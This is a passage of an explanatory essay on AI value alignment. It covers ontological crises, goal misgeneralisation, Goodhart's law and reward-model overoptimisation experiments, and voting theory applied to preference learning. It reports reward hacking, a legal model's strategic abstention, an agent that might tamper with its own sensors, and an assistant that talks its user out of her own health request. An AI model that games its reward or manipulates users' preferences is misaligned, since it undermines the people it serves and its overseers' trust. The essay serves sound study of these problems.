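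A moral concept can also have one successor or several when it is extended to new cases. Armstrong thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is mostly clear. He notes that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is unclear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, people would have had to decide which rights suited beings who might not value the same things. He counts the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extrapolation, even though it contradicted what the writers intended. Someone judging it in 1776 might have called it over-extension.

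### The corridor with an extra square

The most extreme breaks happen when a system replaces its whole picture of what exists, which de Blanc (2011) calls an ontology in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. If a programmer defined an agent's goal in terms of the old ontology, the goal may have no meaning in the new one, and the agent can't plan until it has translated the goal. In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal that depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that is clearly an atom.

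De Blanc proposed translating the goal by matching up the two models. For each state in the new model, a program looks for the old state, or mixture of old states, that behaves most like it. It adjusts the matches until each model predicts the other's results as well as possible.

He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four squares, it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends with the old ends, the second square with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square about evenly between the old second and third. The agent's goal stayed the same, with the right end worth 1 and every other square worth 0.

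The goal survived because it concerned an end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the same matching would have made the new second square worth 1 and the new middle square worth about half. Nothing about the corridor shows whether that is right, because it depends on why anyone wanted the agent there.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He also considered defining goals by what the agent senses, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. He rejected this because the people who build an agent care about the world outside it, and because an agent with such a goal might manipulate its own sensors.

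### Producing rival readings

A system that doesn't notice the ambiguity acts on one reading. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agents learned to run right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ran past it.

Armstrong's team built a test in which a system has to detect that two features that used to occur together no longer do. The system first receives pictures of smiling people with "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with "sad". It then receives pictures of unsmiling faces labelled "happy". It passes if it produces several candidate goals, such as one based on the expression and one based on the writing. Armstrong reports that his team achieved this with fairly standard training methods, though it hadn't been certain beforehand that these would work.

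Even simple images can be sorted by many different features. In another of the team's tasks, each image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could sort the images just as well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by any of hundreds of other fragments. Additional unlabelled images help to narrow down the options. If many of them show a zero above a one, it makes sense to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features, whereas if they show digits with their left and right halves swapped, it makes sense to treat the halves as separate features.

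Unlabelled examples can therefore show which interpretations conflict, but not which one people meant. The tai chi request shows that a crowd can be silent, but we still don't know what the residents disliked about the crowded parks.

Choosing the interpretation that best fits the past data can make matters worse. If developers train an AI on videos of happy people, the goal "make videos like these" will always fit the training data at least as well as "make people happy". Armstrong believes that once designers rule out goals about making videos, a system with a good model of the world would find the intended goal next, because real people's happiness explains the videos far better than stock prices do. He said in the AXRP interview that he hadn't proved this.

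As with the resident on the quiet path, a system that doesn't ask people has to rely on an assumption that isn't in the data to pick a reading. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave an example. Everything he has done fits the theory that he wants a high bank balance, but it fits equally well the theory that he wants a high balance until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore the second theory unless something in Filan's behaviour hints at it, and he agreed that human judgement makes it obvious which changes are relevant. A system might already have learned that sense of relevance from human writing. It could then settle many cases without a new survey, though it would still be using what people had told it before.

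A system might also combine the readings instead of choosing one. Armstrong suggests doing this cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores, which heavily penalises a plan that does badly on any one reading. Suppose the tai chi class scores 1 for low noise and 0.3 for few people, while a small picnic scores 0.6 on both. The class has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.6, but its logarithms add up to −1.20 and the picnic's to −1.02, so the cautious rule picks the picnic. Armstrong offers this as a placeholder for a better method. It does not work when the readings are opposites, such as residents loving crowds or hating them, because no plan is safe on both.

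### When a measure becomes a target

Asking residents could settle whether they minded noise or crowds, but the system would still need to score thousands of possible plans for noise, and any scoring method will be wrong about some of them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the risk of optimising for such a score. Its best-known wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

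*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the regressional form, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that happened to raise them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the causal form, someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for, as when a teacher alters grades. In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure. According to a well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

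The extremal form matters most for a system that goes far beyond its training cases. Selecting for very high scores leads to situations unlike those where anyone checked the score, and the old relationship between score and value no longer holds there. Sometimes the relationship itself changes at some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

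In other cases, the score was too simple from the start, but nobody could have noticed from the range they had seen. Suppose x benches per hectare are worth x − 0.02x² to the residents, and the survey showed them parks with up to 5. A straight line fits closely within that range, since 5 benches are worth 4.5. But the true value peaks at 25 benches and falls to zero at 50, while the straight line gives 50 benches ten times the score of 5. The two meadow curves also looked alike over a short stretch, but here the system actively searches for the place where the line is most wrong.

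*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional form of Goodhart's law as the easiest to overcome, because statistical methods can correct for it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because a system's behaviour can change sharply as it grows more powerful.

### The best of a thousand plans

A calculation shows how much value is lost under the regressional form. Suppose the system draws up 1,000 park plans. Each has a true value V to the residents, but the system has only a score S = V + E, where E is an error. V and E are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

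The best plan by true value is worth about 3.24 on average. The system instead picks the plan with the highest score, which is about 4.58 on average because scores vary √2 times as much as values. Value and error contribute equally to this variation, so on average half of a high score is error. The plan the system picks is therefore worth about 2.3 on average, compared with 3.24 for the best plan.

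A designer who knew how large the errors were could halve every score, and the forecasts would then be right on average. But this would not change the order of the plans, so the residents would still get 2.3. Searching through more plans would help. The highest-scoring of a million plans would be worth about 3.4, out of a possible 4.9.

The gain can vanish when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. If the errors follow the Cauchy distribution, for example, the largest of 1,000 errors is typically in the hundreds. The winning plan then wins because of its error, and its expected value is only about 0.006. Searching more plans made the result worse, since the winner among 100 plans would have had an expected value of about 0.06.

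Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a more general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails than value, the expected value of the options that pass falls back to the average of all the options as the required score rises. If the errors have light tails and value has no upper limit, expected value keeps growing.

Kwa and colleagues then looked at the scores of two open reward models. On text from an ordinary chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests that its errors have light tails. This is reassuring about heavy tails but less so about the extremal form, because the proof for light-tailed errors also requires errors to be independent of value, and they doubted that this is true of real reward models. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to long answers makes its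 largest errors on answers that are long and bad.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, estimated how selective a system can safely be. For heavy-tailed errors, their rough limit is the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and value. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. Safely choosing from the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. For normally distributed errors, their limit is much looser, and a correlation of 0.99 allows the system to select roughly one option in fifty billion. A developer who reports only the correlation therefore leaves out the shape of the errors, which mostly determines how selective the system can safely be.

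Some errors do no harm, such as one that adds the same amount to every score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that the harm depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours. It cites an analysis in which, as optimisation gets stronger, true quality could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. In the worst case El-Mhamdi and Hoang considered, the most extreme errors occur among the worst options, and there is no limit to how bad the chosen option can be.

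### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. They use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising a score so hard that the thing it stands for gets worse. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

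They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning (as in RLHF) and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To compare runs, they needed a measure of how far the answers had moved from those of the original model. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new model gives, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, and then averages over all the new model's answers. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is 0. For the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score followed these curves:

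- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

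The park plans help explain the early rise. The best of n normal values is roughly √(2 log n), and the KL divergence is close to log n, so the gain begins in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence. But when the errors in the park example were normal, the gain never turned into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better.

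The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they held up better under strong optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Using a larger model to write the answers made little difference, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

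Methods that train no separate reward model show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also described these methods well.

The gold model also limits the 2022 experiment, which measured how far the proxies departed from another reward model. Any gap between what human raters choose and what they want would be additional.

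### Newer models and newer scores

Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions when to see a doctor". This makes the score much easier to inspect, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about twenty times as much, graded the same answers to questions from outside the training set.

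On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 per cent by step 600. Many criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a bulleted summary.

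The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a judge that is always too harsh would lower the whole curve, but couldn't make it bend downwards while the other curve rises. A judge that became harsher as the writing style changed could do that, so they also examined the answers and found they had become more uniform and template-like. Hiding a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each step reduced the decline in science scores to 18.0 and 16.4 points, but didn't prevent it.

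The losses can be larger when the score rewards style. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that learned to cite more, use more legal jargon and write answers 86 words longer. On 320 test questions, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which suggests that the model avoided answering many of those 141 questions.

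Accuracy was already falling early in training. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, it fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the recorded KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Training software often records an average per word fragment, so that figure may not be comparable with those of Gao and colleagues. Still, a developer watching only the KL divergence could easily have missed the problem.

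Richer feedback seems to help. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used a model as the expert and trained proxies to imitate its judgements. A proxy that learned only from the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 steps of training, and did so again after every update with fresh scores. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was much more robust. This may be because comments identify which feature of an answer mattered. With only a score, the proxy has to infer this, much as the town's system had to make inferences about noise and crowds from the survey pictures.

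Collecting more comparisons helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, a developer limited by data who has a thousand comparisons would need a trillion to double the gain. The limit also implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

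They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve closely fitted the best gold scores. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth in scores. The theory also assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve. These experiments, like those of Yang and colleagues, used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

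### Whether more capable models do better

Some people think these problems will shrink as models improve. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, an AI told to maximise happiness measures it by counting smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Critics reply that anything so foolish would hardly count as intelligent. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from text written by people. He concludes that intelligence and values are not separate in these models the way they are in such stories.

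More capable models may cope better with unfamiliar situations and strong optimisation. A current language model would probably recognise flowers and candles on a path as a memorial, even if it had never seen one in a survey, because it has read about memorials. It could also guess that people who complain about crowded parks usually mind the noise. The larger reward models tested in 2022 resisted overoptimisation better than the small ones. In the rubric experiments, the weaker judge overrated the largest model least. On the science questions, its scores exceeded the stronger judge's by 37 points for the model with 8 billion parameters, 47 for the one with 4 billion and 48 for the one with 1.7 billion.

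The decline depended less clearly on size. From its peak to the last third of training, the stronger judge's science score fell by about 17 points for the largest model, 22 for the middle one and 16 for the smallest. The largest model lost the smallest share of its peak score, but that share was still a quarter. Its answers were better around step 200 than at step 600. Training rewarded the model for something other than good answers, but probably didn't erase what it knew about them.

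So a model may understand a human concept well and still act on a poor proxy for it if its training rewards the proxy. Heylighen accepts that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is a real problem, and he thinks the main task is to get models to apply the values they have learned. His argument is stronger for a system that uses its own understanding of residents' wishes than for one that developers train hard to maximise a score.

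It is also stronger for familiar cases than for new ones. Human writing can teach a model how people use the word "person" today, but it can't contain an agreed answer about whether surviving Neanderthals would count as persons, because people have never had to reach one. Greater capability may help a model understand what a score was meant to measure, but it may also help the model find flaws in the score. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might stop holding once models could.

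## Combining the values of many people

Even if the town's system understood every resident perfectly and had no faulty score to exploit, it would still have to turn thousands of different wishes into one plan for the parks. That plan could follow a ranking that few or no residents hold.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Three councillors have to decide whether their town should fence a pond. They agree that the town should build the fence only if small children are in real danger there and a fence would keep them out.

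| | Are children in danger? | Would a fence keep them out? | Build the fence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's views are consistent, but no councillor holds the majority's combination of views. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the system counts votes on whether to build the fence, it leaves the pond open, even though most councillors accept each reason for fencing it. If it counts votes on the reasons and draws its own conclusion from them, it builds a fence that two of the three councillors oppose. Developers can therefore end up with different systems depending on whether they ask the same raters about principles or about particular answers.

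Majority preferences can also be circular when people rank options. Ann ranks meadow over pitches over playground, Ben ranks pitches over playground over meadow, and Cara ranks playground over meadow over pitches. By two votes to one, they prefer meadow to pitches, pitches to playground, and playground to meadow. Whichever option the system picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

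### What Arrow and Harsanyi assumed

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule gets round this problem entirely. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one combined ranking, and asked for three things:

- The rule accepts any rankings people submit and always produces a complete ranking without circles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the combined ranking.
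- The combined order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put a third.

Only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences settle every comparison whatever the others want, meets all three conditions. Voting on each pair of options, for example, fails because it can produce circles. The town could still avoid the theorem's result if residents' rankings followed a certain pattern. If the options run from no meadow to all meadow, and every resident likes a plan less the further it is from her favourite amount, majority votes produce no circles.

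Arrow's rules use only rankings, so a resident who would be heartbroken to lose the pond counts the same as one who slightly prefers a flowerbed. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi allowed for strength of preference, which he measured by the gambles people would accept. If Ann is indifferent between a certain bench and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of a bandstand and otherwise nothing, the bench is worth 0.3 times as much to her as the bandstand.

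*The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out Harsanyi's assumptions that each person and the group choose among gambles as expected-utility theory requires, that the group treats its members alike, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that such a group must rank options by adding up its members' utilities.

Different people's values are difficult to measure in a common unit. Suppose a dog owner scores an open field 1 and a fenced one 0, while a parent scores the fenced field 1 and the open one 0. The fields tie when the scores are added. If the parent's scores are multiplied by ten, the fenced field clearly wins, even though she would still accept exactly the same gambles. Someone therefore has to decide how much one person's wishes count against another's, because this can't be worked out from the gambles each would accept.

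The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that adding up utilities also ignores whether people get a fair chance. If two residents want the last allotment equally, the total is the same whether the town gives it to one of them or tosses a coin. Many people think the town should toss the coin, and a group that agrees with them violates Harsanyi's assumption about how groups choose among gambles.

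A commenter on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) thought Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant than Arrow's to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on the wishes people would share on reflection. An AI that could model people's minds well enough to predict those wishes might also be able to tell how strong they are. Today's developers mostly have people's comparisons between options, which reveal much less about how strongly people want each one.

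### How a third answer decides between two

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when developers pool comparisons from people who disagree, the reward model's scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for every other answer a voter ranks below it. The reward model has no information about who made each comparison, so it has to use one set of scores for everybody.

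Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank answer A over B over C, and the other 45 rank B over C over A. If an answer gets one point each time a rater ranks it above another answer, A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. B wins, although 55 raters prefer A to B. Without C, A would have won by 55 to 45.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons gives the same winner. The best-fitting scores imply that raters prefer B to A about 63 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 45 per cent. This error arises because the scores must also fit the comparisons with C, which B always beats and A beats only 55 per cent of the time.

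B may well be the better choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 45 raters rank A last. Someone who prefers A might accept B as a fair compromise, but she would have less reason to if she learned that the result depended on C being the third answer. If the developers had replaced C with an answer D, which the first group ranks between A and B and the second group ranks last, A would have won by 155 points to 90. Arrow's third condition rules out this kind of influence.

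Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner. If 70 raters held the first ranking and 30 the second, A would beat B by 140 points to 130. If the developers then added a near-copy of C that everyone ranked just below C, B would beat A by 230 to 210. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to clones among the known faults of the voting rules that alignment methods use.

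Raters who understand the rule have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55 who prefer A pretended to rank C above B, A would win with 110 points, against 100 for C and 90 for B.

The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so the Borda count is only a guide to what pooling does in actual products.

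Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how pooling feedback can fail people who care a great deal. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose four customers in five lose 1 unit of value from seeing the grant mentioned, while the fifth gains 20. Mentioning it adds 3.2 units per customer on average, but four in five would choose the answer that leaves it out.

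Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value when differences between raters are hidden. Pooling the comparisons does rank the answers correctly when those differences act like random noise that affects every answer equally. They add that playing down extreme preferences is sometimes good, because a system that caters to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

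### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If every rater prefers one answer to another, the first gets more points. But a real reward model can't adjust each score separately, because it calculates scores from features that many answers share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They proved that the standard way of fitting such a model can break two basic requirements:

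- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce it, the model does so.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how a model can score one option above another that everyone prefers. Suppose a model scores park plans by dividing a limited amount of weight between lawn and shade. Most of the plans in its data differ greatly in lawn and barely in shade, so it fits the data best by putting nearly all the weight on lawn. Now suppose two plans are similar, but one has slightly more shade and slightly less lawn. Every resident prefers the shadier plan, but the model gives the other one a higher score.

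This can happen even if developers don't impose such a limit. When raters disagree about which of two plans is better, a large gap between the plans' scores fits some raters' judgments but badly misfits the others', so training keeps the gap small. This keeps the weights small too, much as a limit would.

Unanimity can still fail with more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. Their proof for polynomials uses more options as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10, so that there are always too many for the model to fit freely. They also found that, under suitable assumptions, linear models regain unanimity if the comparisons are chosen so that the differences between options are equally large and point evenly in every direction. This does not restore consistency with the majority.

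Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that meets both requirements. It fills the places in the ranking one at a time, starting with the options that win the most majority contests, and never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers to it. The rule assumes that a linear model could produce each rater's own ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, dropped that assumption. They let each option's score depart from the linear formula and looked for the smallest total departure that would satisfy both requirements. A system can't use those individual corrections on answers it has never seen, so they also devised a second method, which penalises the linear part of the model for each comparison it gets wrong. A heavier penalty makes the linear part break the requirements less often but increases the total departure. On a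 set of real human preferences, the linear model from this method broke the requirements 16 per cent less often than one fitted in the standard way.

The proofs show that violations can happen in cases built to produce them, but not how often they happen in large commercial models or how much harm they do. A model that reverses a unanimous preference between two nearly identical plans breaks the rule, but the residents may hardly notice.

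### How much average value can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility people can lose when a system is trained on comparisons. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility the system could achieve if it knew everyone's utilities to the average utility it achieves after training. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people could get half the average utility that was possible.

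They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a number β describes how reliably people choose what they value more. At β = 5, someone choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best 99.3 per cent of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) when there are many options. This lower bound is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5.

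The limit comes from small groups with strong preferences. Suppose a fifth of residents value a swimming pool at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the pool at 0 and every other option at 0.1. At β = 5, the first group nearly always chooses the pool, and the second, whose preference is weak, still chooses it 38 per cent of the time. The pool therefore wins about half its comparisons, and so does every other option. The system can't distinguish the pool from the other options, although residents value the pool at 0.2 on average and each of the others at only 0.08.

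The distortion of RLHF is worse than this minimum. With no limit on how far training can move the model, Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most with its square, and the upper bound at β = 5 is about 6.4. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β. For example, most comparisons might set A or B against a popular answer C, which the limit prevents the model from giving often. The scores for A and B would then reflect how each did against C, so the model may choose the wrong one. The exponential growth depends on a mismatch between the answers people compared and those the model starts out giving. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

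They found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum distortion whether or not there is a limit on how far the model can move. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in comparisons on average. Without the limit, it would always give answer A in the example above with 55 and 45 raters, because A beats both other answers, even though nearly half the raters rank A last. Distortion measures the average over everyone, so a method can score well on it and still serve a minority badly.

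### Strength and clarity in CEV

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to take account of how strongly people want things rather than follow a simple majority vote. In his example, a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent. Similarly, if 60 per cent of the town vaguely wanted shorter grass but would grumble about it either way, they could lose to 10 per cent with a settled conviction that the town should leave the grass for nesting birds.

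Yudkowsky called the deciding quantity "coherence". It rises as more people actively agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and it falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. He gave no formula. If the system multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wishes, each person in the 10 per cent would have to count for more than six people in the 60 per cent for the smaller group to outweigh the larger. The system would also need a common unit for measuring strength across people, as it would if it added up utilities under Harsanyi's theorem.

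The rule also favours caution. Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to block an action than to start one, so he required more agreement to steer people towards one specific future than to rule one out. As an example, he imagined that people's very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake very highly, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but was probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

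Arbital's article argues that animal-rights activists wouldn't need to seize control of the system. In a world run by a superintelligence, few people would strongly want to hurt animals, so a small group strongly opposed to it should be enough to prevent it. But a rule that gives weight to how strongly people want something can also empower those who strongly want something terrible.

### Bargaining with fanatics

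Arbital suggests that a negotiating parliament might handle such differences in strength. Delegates represent everyone's extrapolated wishes and bargain over what the AI should do. In Nick Bostrom's version, they bargain as if one delegate's vote, drawn at random, would decide everything. No draw takes place, but this assumption determines what each side can demand.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg showed how badly a vote among people's delegates could turn out. He imagined a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment unless the other delegates agree to a lesser one. The other delegates have to treat each such vote as a real chance of the worst punishment, so they agree to the lesser one.

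Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of the argument in a note on Arbital. Suppose 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else wants heaven, a random draw gives an ordinary person a 99 per cent chance of +1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100, which averages −0.01. She would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to her, so the 1 per cent can demand everything in return for not creating hell. Even one person in a million would have the same power if hell were a million times as bad as heaven is good, and Cederborg thought a clever enough AI could always think of something worse.

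Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. His concession applies to one way of bargaining, not to the 2004 coherence rule, under which strong and clear opposition from nearly everybody would block the fanatics.

Cederborg would not accept majority rule, because any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He proposed that the AI ignore a preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat. The rule would be harder to apply to ordinary conflicts, because people can hurt others without having any preference about them. The football club's wish for floodlights isn't about its neighbours,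 though the lights keep them awake. The rule could also exclude a victim's wish to see her attacker in prison, because that wish is about him and he is unlikely to approve of counting it.

### Keeping more than one ranking

A developer doesn't always have to merge people's rankings. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, a system could keep a separate reward model for each group and record each group's size. Together, the two models and the group sizes would predict every comparison correctly, whereas the single model predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

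Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer a range of likely scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed about the answer or followed different instructions. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent of tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A version that gave ranges and marked down answers with uncertain scores did so in 13.4 per cent. It was slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers, at 66.2 per cent compared with 68.2 for the ordinary model.

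Other methods give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half the users value only one answer and the other half value only another. On average, any fixed policy gives these users half the value they could have, while a system that knows each user's group can satisfy everyone. Real groups overlap, since a resident may be both a dog owner and a parent. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that, given enough comparisons, achieves the minimum distortion identified by Gölz and colleagues for every listed group at once. It measures each group's result against the best single policy for that group.

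On people's ratings of four coffees, the method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means the best single policy for that group would have given it 8 per cent more value than the method did, and 28 per cent more than Nash learning did. Coffee is an easy case because nobody minds what someone else drinks. The method also requires knowing which groups a person belongs to, and it can't improve on the general limit if membership doesn't help predict what people want.

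*MaxMin-RLHF* trains a single system to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists this approach, personalisation and Nash learning as ways to make the method of combining preferences more explicit, but notes that some of this work has appeared only in preprints.

Personalised answers work better for a chatbot than for a park. The town could keep one field open for dogs and fence another for toddlers, but it has only one pond, so every resident has to live with the same decision about it. Arbital discusses a small case of this kind, in which two people want juice and a helper can bring only one sort. The helper should first look for a juice they both like. If there isn't one, it should look for a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way.

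## Systems that change their users' preferences

Methods for combining people's wishes take those wishes as given, but a system that deals with people every day can change them. For example, if two people want different juices and a helper can bring only one kind, the helper could persuade one person to like what the other likes. If developers train a system to satisfy people, it may score better by changing what they want than by giving them what they already want.

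*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so it does that and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made her original request.

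Training can produce this behaviour without anyone programming it. It strengthens whatever earned a high score, whether the score rose because Alice's meals improved or because she stopped minding. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that systems designed to fulfil people's intentions will therefore converge on changing those intentions, even if they never seek power. In their simulations, an AI drastically changed people's goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. But the programmers decide how much the simulated people resist, so these results can't show that real systems will converge in this way.

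### A reward function that changes

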